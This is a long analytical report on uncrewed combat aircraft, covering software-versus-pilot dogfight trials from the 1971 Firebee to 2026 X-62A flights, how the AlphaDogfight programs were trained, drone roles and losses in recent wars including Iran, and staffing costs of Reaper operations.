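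Little in a CCA's hardware requires it to be commanded from a fighter. In the October test, the F-22 pilot gave instructions and software flew the uncrewed aircraft. An officer in a larger aircraft farther back could in principle have sent the same instructions. If the software becomes reliable enough to need only occasional orders, the case for keeping the person who gives them in a fighter will depend on the communications link and on what that person can perceive from the cockpit. Software had already flown against human pilots in simulated and live dogfights by the time the production contracts were signed, so flying skill alone is unlikely to decide whether that person stays in a fighter.

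A more immediate risk is that the CCA will grow, as the UCAV did. The Valkyrie's designers aimed for $2 million to $3 million per aircraft, while the first CCAs, which are more capable, cost up to about $30 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that the next batch could be more complicated and include stealth technology. Each improvement would make the aircraft more useful on its own but also give commanders another reason to avoid losing one.

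## Tests of software against fighter pilots

A contest between an uncrewed aircraft and a fighter pilot tests only some parts of the pilot's work. The organisers decide which parts by choosing what information the machine receives about its opponent, which weapons count and what either side has to avoid. The first well-known contest did not involve a software pilot.

### A drone against two Phantoms, 1971

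The Firebee was a jet-powered drone that people flew by radio as a practice target for fighter crews. It was 23 feet long and could fly at more than 700 miles an hour, but the standard version could turn at only about 3 g. Its developers built one that could hold 6 g for several seconds, roughly what crewed fighters of the time could do. They challenged Commander John C. Smith, who ran the US Navy's Top Gun school, to shoot it down.

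Isegoria's *As usual, nobody liked a smart robot* (2023), an extract from David Hambling's book *Swarm Troopers*, describes how Smith and his wingman attacked repeatedly in F-4 Phantoms. They fired two radar-guided Sparrow missiles and two heat-seeking Sidewinders, and all four missed. The unarmed Firebee kept circling into a firing position behind them. The military concluded that it was "too sophisticated" for training, judging it as the target it had been built to be rather than as a fighter.

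The four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because in Vietnam the Sparrow hit only about one time in ten and the Sidewinder about one time in six. At those rates, four such shots would all miss more than half the time, whatever the target did. The Firebee's position behind the Phantoms is better evidence, because it didn't depend on how well the missiles worked. But it shows only that a small jet could turn well when a person flew it remotely over an unjammed radio link.

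An armed version passed a different test that December. In a history of uncrewed combat aircraft from the US Air Force's Air University, Clark describes a Firebee carrying a Maverick missile towards an old radar van in the desert, which stood in for an air-defence site. The operator saw the van on a television screen from about five miles away. The missile's own camera locked on at two and a half miles, and it hit the van squarely.

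In January 1972 the Air Force asked how many armed drones it could send to South-East Asia, but it never used any there. Clark gives two main technical reasons. Pilots could not find North Vietnam's well-camouflaged missile sites by eye, so a television camera was unlikely to do better, and the drone needed a radio link that would resist jamming. The desert test had covered neither problem, because the van was not hidden and nobody jammed the link.

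### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA asked eight teams, ranging from a university institute to Lockheed Martin, to write software that could win a dogfight, a fight between aircraft close enough for their pilots to see each other. DARPA wanted to find out whether this was feasible before starting a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which would put such software into real aircraft and try to earn pilots' trust in it.

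The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. Each fight put one simulated F-16 against another for up to five minutes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules Lockheed's team faced. The aircraft had only guns, which did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the attacker's nose. The simulator did not model bullets. The cone was about 17 feet across at 500 feet and about 105 feet across, roughly twice the length of an F-16, at 3,000 feet.

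The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet. A gun held on target at 500 feet therefore did damage five times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if it took enough damage or flew below 1,000 feet.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account of the final, which took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company new to this kind of defence work, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the last round between teams. Its software then fought five times against a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, with neither side starting at an advantage. Heron won all five fights, mostly with quick shots as the two aircraft first met. In the fifth, Banger survived those early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn, but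 he still lost.

Between equal opponents, a given side would win five fights in a row only one time in 32. Lockheed's software, the runner-up, was a different program, and it also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0 under these rules. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

### How a dogfighting program learns

Lockheed's team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers have to define a state, an action and a reward for such a system.

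The state, which is the information the program receives, included the aircraft's own position, speed, attitude, fuel and damage, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and damage. Each action was a setting for the throttle and for the controls that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft, and the program chose a new one 50 times a second. A neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, turned each state into an action, and training changed the numbers.

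The reward was the hardest part to design. The simulator gave points only for damage, which an untrained program moving the controls more or less at random would hardly ever inflict. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards and penalties, with advice from fighter pilots. One penalty for their attacking programs was (θ/180)^(4/9), where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. The program lost 0.73 points when the nose was 90 degrees off, 0.36 at 18 degrees and nothing when it pointed straight at the target. The penalty falls fastest over the last few degrees, which encourages accurate aim. Another penalty rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet above the ground to almost 4 points at 1,200 feet, so the program learned to pull up before it reached the 1,000-foot floor.

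The training method also rewarded variety. At each step, it added to the reward a weighted bonus that was larger when the program spread its choices over many actions. Without such a bonus, a program can settle on the first tactic that works and never find a better one.

Lockheed trained three specialist programs. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, and the other two took shots from any direction, one more cautiously. A fourth program chose among the specialists ten times a second. Each specialist took up to a month to train, and the fourth program took up to a week.

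The programs first trained against simple scripted aircraft. Once they were winning more than half of their fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of its own software and imitations of rival teams' programs. Training a program against copies of itself, called self-play, gives it opponents that improve as it does. DeMay and colleagues used self-play to train their own practice opponents. Their system stored each version that won often enough and drew later opponents from the store, choosing the stronger ones more often. This mix of opponents kept a program from learning to beat only one style of flying.

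DeMay and colleagues warn that hand-made rewards often encourage behaviour that the designers did not intend. Pope and colleagues found that moving a trained program to a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The program acted 50 times a second, so the differences built up, and it lost some fights it would otherwise have won. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

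### What the simulator left out

The simulator sent the programs the opponent's exact position and movement at every moment, with no sensor errors, so they could track an opponent directly behind or below as easily as one straight ahead. Real pilots can lose sight of their opponent, which is one of the most common ways to lose a dogfight. DeMay and colleagues list the programs' "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the trials.

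The organisers tried to make the contest fair by giving Banger a virtual-reality headset meant to show him the same information the software had, including his opponent's distance and direction. But he had to read and interpret the display, while the software received the numbers directly. He also had to fight in virtual reality, where pilots seldom train. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which had entered a team, thought the outcome might have been different in an environment that pilots were used to.

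The lack of danger probably mattered as much. Heron's software won mainly by flying straight at its opponent and shooting from the front. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots close at about 1,500 feet a second, so they cross the firing zone, from 3,000 feet apart down to 500, in about 1.6 seconds. The software could adjust its aim some 80 times in that interval. At 500 feet, the pilots of real aircraft would have a third of a second left to avoid a collision, but the simulation deducted no points for a near miss. American training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the collision risk, so Banger had spent his career avoiding them.

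That makes the score a poor estimate of how the two would have done in real F-16s. The result still has some value, because Heron's software aimed more accurately than a very good pilot, and an air force might accept the risk of a collision in an aircraft with nobody aboard. A fairer contest would have included sensor errors and a penalty for flying too close, both of which come with flying a real aircraft.

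### Software in a real F-16

In September 2020 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that software would fly full-size aircraft against human pilots in 2024. This was one of the few dated forecasts in the field, and it came true about a year early.

DARPA's programme first continued in simulation, and Johns Hopkins APL was still working on the next phase in 2021. The programme then moved to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School used to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory had helped pay for changes that let engineers test new software on it quickly. The companies involved included Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, which had both competed in AlphaDogfight, and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems.

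Software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Over the next ten months the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, often between one flight and the next. In September 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights over California against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive positions, moved on to attacking ones, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off, but did not have to during the dogfights.

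DARPA and the Air Force announced the flights in April 2024 but declined to say who had won. The flights are good evidence about the software's safety but, without a score, only weak evidence about its skill. They showed that software trained in simulation could fly a real fighter near another aircraft while obeying the limits that human pilots observe in training. Heron's simulated F-16 had faced no such limits, and the public cannot tell whether the software was still better than the pilot once it had to keep its distance.

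In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while software flew it. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that the X-62A chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. Kendall, who was then deciding whether to buy a new crewed fighter, publicly showed confidence in the software by taking the ride, but the flight added little to the evidence on whether software or a pilot would win a dogfight.

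### The Gripen flights and fighting at long range

Most modern air fights begin, and many end, before either pilot can see the other. Pilots find each other by radar and fire missiles from tens of kilometres away. The flying is gentler than in a dogfight, but the decisions are harder. A pilot has to judge when a missile can reach its target, when to turn away from the enemy's missile, and how much to trust an incomplete picture of where the other aircraft are.

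In 2025, Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence software company, tested software in simulated long-range combat. Helsing's program, Centaur, flew a Gripen E on three flights between 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot aboard each time. It manoeuvred the fighter and told the pilot when to fire, but no flight involved firing a live missile. The early opponents were virtual, but on the last flight Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot.

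The companies called the flights a success but did not publish a tally of wins and losses. Both had a product to sell, so their opinion is weaker evidence than a score would be. The flights did show that a production fighter could carry such software, which tests on the X-62A, a one-off research aircraft, could not show.

### Live missiles

Later that year two uncrewed jets shot down targets. In the November test described earlier, Turkey's Kızılelma tracked its target with its own radar. In December an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with an AMRAAM, the standard American radar-guided missile. The crew of an F/A-18F fighter supplied data on the target, and people aboard an E-7A, a large radar aircraft, gave the MQ-28 permission to attack.

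The US Air Force followed in 2026. In July, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that one of the service's Collaborative Combat Aircraft had fired a live AMRAAM. The Turkish and Australian shots had come more than seven months earlier, although the article called this one a world first. On 4 December, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported the first live shots by General Atomics' version of the aircraft.

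A live shot, unlike a simulated one, tests whether the missile separates cleanly from the aircraft, receives the right data and finds the target. But once the missile is on its way it guides itself, as it would from a crewed fighter, so a hit mostly shows that the missile and the equipment that supplied the target's position worked. Target drones also usually fly a planned route over an empty range, where everyone involved knows there is nothing else to hit.

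### The tests of 2026

DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that software was flying an F-16 taken from the ordinary fleet. Engineers had fitted the aircraft with a kit that connects to its flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. A pilot in the cockpit uses a switch to hand over control or take it back. The Air Force has converted several F-16s this way, so it can test more than one program at a time and move on to fights between groups of aircraft.

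The X-62A also returned with a new sensor, an infrared search-and-track pod. The pod detects an aircraft's heat and, unlike a radar, sends out no signal that could warn the target. On its own, it measures direction but not distance. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that software used data from the pod to carry out 27 interceptions in eight flights. The live target was a T-38, a small two-seat training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). These flights are relevant to the biggest flaw in AlphaDogfight because the software had to work from a real sensor's imperfect data. However, an interception ends when the aircraft reaches a good position, and the target does not have to fight back.

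By September 2026, software was "routinely" flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA was turning to combat at longer range.

The table groups the tests by the parts of the pilot's work set out at the start. It omits responsibility, which only people can hold.

| Test | Flying | Finding the opponent | Choosing what to do | Use of weapons |
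|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebee against F-4s, 1971 | People, by radio | People | People | Unarmed |
| Armed Firebee, 1971 | People, by radio | People, by television | People | Operator fired a live missile |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Software, in simulation | Simulator gave exact position | Software | Automatic damage when aim was good |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Software, safety pilots aboard | Few details published | Software | No live shots |
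| Gripen E, 2025 | Software, safety pilot aboard | Aircraft's systems; some opponents virtual | Software | Software advised; no live shots |
| Kızılelma, 2025 | Uncrewed | Its own radar | Few details published | Live missile hit a target |
| MQ-28, 2025 | Uncrewed | Crewed fighter supplied data | Shared with crews nearby | Live missile, after people approved |
| Fleet F-16, 2026 | Software, pilot aboard | Automated sensors | Few details published | No live shots reported |
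| X-62A, 2026 | Software | Infrared pod | Software, for interceptions | No live shots reported |

### From winning a fight to fighting a war

The strongest results come from a task that the organisers had fully specified, a one-on-one gun fight with good information. Software beat expert pilots at this task in 2020 and has improved since. These results are strong evidence against the claim that a machine cannot fly a fighter well enough to win a dogfight.

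Reliability over a long campaign is much harder to establish because it takes so many trials. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's interceptions succeeded at the first attempt, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, an air force that flew 100 interceptions a day would have about ten failures daily. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive flights without a failure. They can run millions of fights in a simulator, but these cover only the problems its designers thought to include. Lockheed's team, for example, did not expect a new graphics processor to change who won.

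Range tests also seldom include deception. The pilot of a T-38 over California was not pretending to fly an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Enemies use such tricks and change them when the other side catches on. Ehrhard gives an example from 1966, when the Americans sent cheap drones with radar reflectors over North Vietnam to draw missiles away from reconnaissance drones. The trick reportedly worked, but the radar operators soon learned to tell the decoys from the real thing. Software in the operators' place would have had to detect the trick and adjust within weeks, or its engineers would have had to retrain it that quickly, and a contest with fixed rules does not test either ability.

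Who may authorise an attack is a political and legal decision. Test results may persuade a government to delegate more authority, but no score can settle the matter. The people aboard the E-7A approved the MQ-28's shot under authority from their government, and the drone would not have acquired that authority by shooting more accurately.

Supporters of uncrewed fighters can reply that the technical gaps have been closing fast. Software moved from a simulator to a real fighter, a unique research aircraft, in 28 months, and to a fleet F-16 less than four years after that. In 2020 it had perfect information and imaginary guns, but by 2026 it was using an infrared sensor and live missiles. A sceptic who predicted in 2020 that software would not manage one of these steps would have been wrong within six years.

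That is a good reason not to treat the current limits as permanent, but it is less useful for predicting when an air force could do without pilots, because engineers have taken the steps that were easiest to test first. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was running DARPA's work on long-range combat, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well such software would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of modern war. Camouflage and jamming kept the armed Firebee out of Vietnam after it had passed its test. Onboard software eases the jamming problem, but finding an enemy who is trying to hide has been tested much less, and none of the published contests appears to have combined hiding, jamming and decoys in one fight.

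## What uncrewed aircraft have taken over in war

Combat records are better evidence than the tests of which jobs uncrewed aircraft have taken over, because the tests left out the hiding, jamming and deception that happen in war. Uncrewed aircraft look most important when people count flying hours and least important when they count the weight of bombs dropped. A drone that watches one road for 24 hours logs as much flying time as six fighters on four-hour missions, but the fighters may drop dozens of bombs and the drone none. Most of the figures also come from the armed forces that fought or the companies that sold the aircraft.

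### Reconnaissance

From 1964 to 1975 the US Air Force flew the Lightning Bug, a camera-carrying version of the Firebee drone, over China and North Vietnam. A transport aircraft launched it in mid-air, it followed a programmed route, and in later years a helicopter caught it as it came down by parachute. Ehrhard counts more than 3,500 combat flights. He puts combat losses at 200, while HistoryNet gives 544, about a third of them due to mechanical failure. Excluding those failures still leaves about 360, and neither source explains the difference.

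Crewed aircraft did nearly all the reconnaissance in that war. Drones made 3 per cent of the flights during the whole conflict and 12 per cent in 1972, their busiest year. That year crews flew 3,853 tactical reconnaissance missions, and many airmen died or became prisoners. The proportions reversed in only one campaign, the B-52 raids of December 1972. Monsoon cloud hid Hanoi from aircraft at normal heights, so the Air Force sent 77 drones under it but only 12 crewed RF-4Cs. Together they photographed 93 per cent of the targets that commanders wanted checked for damage.

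Even these drones replaced few crews. Ehrhard concludes that commanders "simply would not have" sent crewed aircraft to the places the drones covered, so the drones improved information more than they saved lives. His clearest example is a flight of 13 February 1966, when the Air Force used a Lightning Bug as bait, meant to take a direct hit from a surface-to-air missile and transmit the missile's guidance and fuse signals to a crewed aircraft at a safe distance. No crew had done that job before, so the drone added a new task instead of taking over an existing one. Drones also created work for crews. In 1969 crewed jamming aircraft flew 75 missions a month to protect them, and fighters guarded the aircraft that launched them.

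Navigation limited what the drones could do alone. The Lightning Bug's navigation system drifted by about 3 per cent of the distance flown. After a 200-mile approach, the drone had an even chance of straying six to nine miles off its track during a 100-mile photographic run. At low level, it had to pass within a mile of the target. Until the ceasefire of 1973, the drones covered fewer than half of their planned targets. The Air Force reduced the drone fleet after the war, partly because of competition from satellites.

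Crewed and uncrewed aircraft still share reconnaissance. CSIS's *The Evolution of Airpower*, a study of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, finds that forces in both have used reusable drones mainly for intelligence and surveillance. Drones have probably passed the role test for watching the ground near the front line. Crews still fly reconnaissance farther away. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command that fought Iran that year, lists the crewed U-2 and RC-135 as well as the uncrewed Reaper.

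### Watching and striking where defences are weak

The Predator had flown about 6,600 combat hours before the attacks of September 2001, by Ehrhard's count. By January 2011 the total had passed 500,000, according to HistoryNet. The US Air Force flew one uncrewed combat patrol a day at the start of the Iraq war in 2003 and more than 40 a day by the time the HistoryNet article appeared. These aircraft could watch a house or a road for up to 30 hours, and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had almost nothing that could reach them.

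Drones have displaced some crewed aircraft in war. In its 2010 budget, the Pentagon told the Air Force to retire 250 fighters, partly to pay for more drones. In the 2016 campaign against Islamic State in the Libyan city of Sirte, Reapers made more than 60 per cent of 495 air strikes, their wing commander said at a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Marine Corps jets and helicopters flew alongside them. Some of the Reapers' missiles landed less than 100 feet from friendly troops, providing close support that armies had long expected from crewed aircraft.

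### Suppression of air defences

Drones first helped to suppress air defences by drawing fire. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israel sent American-made target drones towards Egyptian missile batteries, where they looked like an attacking formation. The Egyptians switched on their radars, and missiles that home on radar signals followed close behind the drones and disabled them. Crewed aircraft then bombed the batteries. Israel did much the same to Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982, and the United States launched 40 target drones towards Baghdad in the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War. Crewed aircraft still did most of the destruction in all three cases.

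In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan used drones both to find and to destroy Armenian air defences, including parts of the long-range S-300 system. It used Turkish TB2s, which are slow armed drones, and Israeli Harops, which dive into their targets and so count as missiles in this report. *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026), from the American research institute FPRI, calls the videos of these strikes "more revelatory than innovative", because Israel and the United States had long used drones to spot such sites. The videos are also a poor basis for a success rate, because Azerbaijan chose which ones to publish and had little reason to show misses.

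The same problem affects the evidence from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. FPRI examined more than 35 American videos and found that drones had helped destroy at least three radars and a range of missile launchers, from copies of 1950s Soviet designs to one of Iran's modern types. In several videos, the drone marked the target with a laser while another aircraft dropped the bomb. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said strikes on 1,500 sites had destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). It is impossible to tell from a few dozen videos how many of those sites drones hit. FPRI also thinks Reapers could work deep inside Iran only because the US Air Force had won control of the air in places.

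### Deep strike

The best figures for deep strike come from Israel's 12-day air campaign against Iran in June 2025. In the opening attack, about 200 fighters fired more than 330 weapons at over 100 targets, some of them 1,500 kilometres from Israel. Over the whole campaign, fighters made about 1,400 strikes and armed drones about 500, using some 4,300 weapons against 900 targets, according to Israeli military totals in FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Drones therefore made about 26 per cent of the strikes.

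The drones' share of the weapons was probably smaller. JINSA, an American institute that interviewed Israeli pilots, reported that crews dropped 3,709 bombs. If that figure and the military's total of 4,300 cover the same kinds of weapon, crews delivered 86 per cent of the total, but FPRI notes that JINSA's "bombs" may not include missiles. Israel, which lost no crewed aircraft, used fighters to attack factories, headquarters and nuclear sites, while its drones stayed over Iran around the clock and hunted mobile missile launchers.

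No uncrewed aircraft or missile could have attacked the deepest target. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on two nuclear sites, one inside a mountain. Each bomb weighs nearly eight times as much as all the weapons a Reaper drone can carry. The Americans attacked a third site, whose main buildings stood above ground, with more than two dozen cruise missiles from a submarine instead.

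Single-use weapons have taken over much more of this role where the attacker cannot control the air. CSIS counted more than 11,000 missiles, one-way drones and similar weapons that Russia launched into Ukraine between September 2022 and October 2024, or about 14 a day. Crews still take part, because Russian bombers launch some of the cruise missiles, but they do so from a safe distance. Ukraine had no comparable long-range bomber force, although its crewed Su-24 strike aircraft launched British and French cruise missiles. In June 2025 it used trucks to carry small drones past Russia's air defences and launched them near airfields to attack the bombers parked there.

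### Air-to-air combat

Combat against crewed fighters is the role that uncrewed aircraft have taken over least. North Vietnamese fighters sometimes crashed, or flew into their own side's missiles, while chasing Lightning Bug drones. HistoryNet reports that one of these unarmed drones contributed to the loss of five fighters. In December 2002 an Iraqi MiG-25 shot down a Predator that had fired a small heat-seeking missile at it.

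In Ukraine, cheap drones now destroy other drones in the air. This reduces the need for fighters and expensive missiles, but only for a task that hardly existed before drones. The uncrewed jets that shot down targets in tests in 2025 and 2026 have apparently not yet shot down a crewed fighter in war.

### What happens to slow aircraft

A Reaper's long wings and small propeller engine let it stay up for more than 24 hours, but they also make it slow and easy to hit. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, shot down more than a dozen after late 2023. Defence Industry Europe puts the losses in March and April 2025 alone at seven or more. *MQ-9s Over Iran*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that some of the missiles home in on heat and so give little warning. Houthi missiles also threatened crewed aircraft. Two F-16 pilots won medals in 2025 for dodging them, but a Reaper lacks the speed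 and agility to do the same.

Losses over Iran were far heavier. By August 2026 the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the 185 it had before the war, three American officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). By October Iran claimed 54, and the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) repeated that figure. Some of the 45 crashed when their communications link failed, a fourth American official said, and an Iranian missile hit at least one in its hangar in Jordan.

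The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged by early October, 49 of them uncrewed. The other 32 include tankers, helicopters and eight F-15s that returned to service after light damage. Only five crewed fighters and attack jets were total losses. Three F-15Es were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait, and one F-15E and one A-10 were lost to Iranian fire.

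The two groups did not run the same risks, so the count of forty-five against two does not prove that uncrewed aircraft are much easier to destroy. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew both F-16s and Reapers, pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* that nobody outside the military knows how often each flew within range of Iranian missiles. He said any aircraft is vulnerable while it circles a target area looking for launchers.

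Roughly one Reaper was lost for every 400 hours flown over Iran. About a dozen orbited there at a time during the heaviest fighting, which would come to some 11,500 hours over 40 days, and nearly 30 had been lost by 20 May, though some of those losses came after the ceasefire or on the ground. A similar rate can't be calculated for fighters because the Pentagon has not published their flying hours over Iran.

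Commanders accepted these losses because no crews died with the aircraft. Israel likewise accepted the loss of dozens of uncrewed aircraft in Iran, but at least twice turned back crewed formations on their way there because they were in danger, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026). Ehrhard's point about Vietnam still held in part half a century later, since drones kept flying when commanders would not risk crews.

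The US Air Force also tried to make the Reapers harder to hit. HeliOps reported that the service's special operations commander told senators AI tools had sped up warnings of Iranian threats to Reapers and other aircraft. People had previously needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass on this intelligence. Faster warnings help a slow aircraft stay out of a missile's range, but they cannot help it outrun a missile already in the air.

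### Jammed links

In the 1990s, satellite navigation solved the problem of inaccurate navigation, which had been the Lightning Bug's main weakness, but jamming in Ukraine has partly brought it back. CSIS reports that Russian jammers have consistently disrupted GPS signals and drones' control links, and have become better at degrading Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces use. A drone that loses GPS may miss its target even if its control link still works. Jamming works less well against a stronger opponent. FPRI found two videos from 2026 in which American drones helped destroy the Iranian jammers meant to stop them.

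A drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable that it unwinds behind it, instead of by radio. The cable can't be jammed, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. CSIS calls the method unwieldy and doubts that it would suit a battlefield with many thousands of drones.

Another answer is to have the drone do more of the work itself. Some Israeli bombs already compare camera images with stored pictures of the target area to find the target without GPS, and a drone can navigate in a similar way. Software can also complete an attack after the link fails, if a person has already picked the target. Choosing a target without help is harder, and CSIS wrote that AI-enabled weapons able to do so had barely appeared in combat, if at all.

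The simplest way to get drones through is to send more than the enemy can stop. Ukraine claims it can build 2.5 million a year. How well this works depends on the defences. Israel's defences stopped over 99 per cent of the Iranian drones launched in June 2025 but only 86 per cent of the ballistic missiles, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025). At 99 per cent, an attacker has to launch 100 drones for each one that arrives. That can still be worthwhile if the drones are cheap and the defender runs short of interceptors, but it did not work for Iran against Israel.

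### Have drones made fighters marginal?

Elon Musk claimed in 2024 that drones had already made crewed fighters obsolete, but other forecasts are more cautious. CSIS expects weapons with AI to reduce the need for human pilots, but says it is too early to tell whether that will take years or decades. Defense Daily's *Drones May Play Significant Role in Future Air Superiority* reports the view that the wars in Ukraine and Iran suggest autonomous drones may dominate future major conflicts.

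The Mitchell Institute (2024), which belongs to an association that campaigns for air power, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Ukraine. It argued that the war took the course it did because neither side won control of the air, and that winning it would take both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. After the fighting over Iran, a commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise argued that "we need both".

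The available figures give very different answers, depending on the war and the measure.

| Campaign | What was counted | Uncrewed share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, whole war | Reconnaissance flights | 3% | Ehrhard |
| Hanoi, December 1972 | Flights by drones and RF-4Cs | 87% | Ehrhard |
| Libya, 2016 | Air strikes | Over 60% | Commander of the Reaper wing |
| Israel's wars, October 2023 to June 2025 | Air force flying hours | 60% | Israel Ministry of Defense |
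| Israel's wars, October 2023 to June 2025 | Strike operations | 50% | Israel Ministry of Defense |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli strikes | About 26% | Israeli military |

Israel's two 2025 entries for strikes differ because the larger one includes Gaza, where drones faced hardly any air defences. All Israel News reported that an executive of Elbit, which makes Israeli drones, said drones flew about 70 per cent of the flying hours in the June war. Drones could therefore fly most of the hours but make only a quarter of the strikes.

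General Kenneth Wilsbach, the head of the US Air Force, gave the strongest testimony for the drones in May 2026. He told Congress that "No other platform is even close" to the Reaper in the number of strikes on Iran. He is a career fighter pilot, and his service had planned to retire the Reaper, so he had little reason to exaggerate its role. But he gave no number, and the Reaper could have made more strikes than any other type without making most of them. CENTCOM listed nine crewed types of fighter, bomber and attack jet in the campaign. If Reapers had made 30 per cent of the strikes and those nine types had shared the rest equally, each would have made less than 8 per cent, but crewed aircraft would still have made 70 per cent in total.

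Crewed aircraft lead by even more in the weight of bombs dropped. The Israeli military said that its air force had dropped about 19,000 munitions on Iran in 2026 and the US Air Force about 17,000. Drones dropped some of these, but a Reaper carries at most 3,850 pounds of weapons and a B-52 about 70,000. Iran, which had no air force able to reach Israel, fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel and 850 at the Gulf states, along with many drones. Israel and the United States dropped about 26 munitions for every ballistic missile Iran fired, and they could keep returning to a target until they had destroyed it.

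Crewed aircraft remained important over Iran, but drones also took over a job that fighter crews had done badly, hunting mobile missile launchers. In 1991, crews searched for Iraqi Scuds with very little confirmed success. Over Iran, the United States struck more than 4,000 targets that appeared during the fighting, and Reapers concentrated on finding and attacking such targets.

The war in Ukraine better supports the view that fighters have become marginal, but drones were not the main cause. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* recounts that Russia had won control of the air in several places by early March 2022 but lost it by the ninth day of the invasion, because Ukraine had restored part of its surface-to-air missile network. Ground-based missiles kept both sides' fighters away from enemy airspace, and drones then did much of the work that the fighters could not. Russian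 jets still drop heavy glide bombs from behind the front, and Ukraine pressed its allies for F-16s, which it uses against cruise missiles and drones. An air force that could destroy such defences, as Israel did in Iran, might not need to fight this way. Neither war shows whether the United States or China could destroy the other's defences.

Even where drones and missiles have not replaced fighters, they threaten them by attacking the airfields that fighters need. The Mitchell Institute (2026) warns that small drones can endanger air bases by arriving often and in large numbers. An Iranian strike on a base in Jordan in September 2026 lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10. The analyst Mark Cancian found that 90 per cent of American aircraft losses in war games of a conflict over Taiwan happened on the ground, Task & Purpose reported. He wants hardened shelters and faster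 runway repairs. Larger drones such as the Reaper need runways too, so replacing crewed aircraft with drones would not remove this danger unless the drones could operate without large bases.

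## Cost, staffing and accident records

Supporters promise that uncrewed aircraft will save lives, cut costs and require fewer people. In American records, remotely piloted aircraft have usually cost less per hour than crewed aircraft doing similar work, but they have not reduced the Air Force's total costs or staffing.

### The people behind one aircraft

The US Air Force uses a group of four aircraft, called a combat line, to keep one Predator or Reaper over a target day and night. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021) counts 49 people at the line's control site, usually in the United States, and 59 at an airfield near the war. That makes 108 people for each aircraft on station, or 27 for each aircraft in the line. General Atomics, which builds both types, helped pay for the study, so CSIS had no obvious reason to inflate the count.

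Ten of the 108 are pilots at the control site. Split among them, the 168 hours in a week come to about 17 each at the controls, and they need the rest for briefings, training, leave and sleep. Ten sensor operators work beside them and aim the cameras. The satellite delay prevents these crews from landing the aircraft by hand, so three more pilots and three more sensor operators handle take-offs and landings from the airfield over a direct radio link. More than half of the 108 are maintainers.

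CSIS left the analysts who study the video out of the total because a crewed aircraft carrying the same camera for the same number of hours would need just as many. That is fair when comparing two aircraft, but it understates how many people an air force must hire, because drones stay up longer and produce more video.

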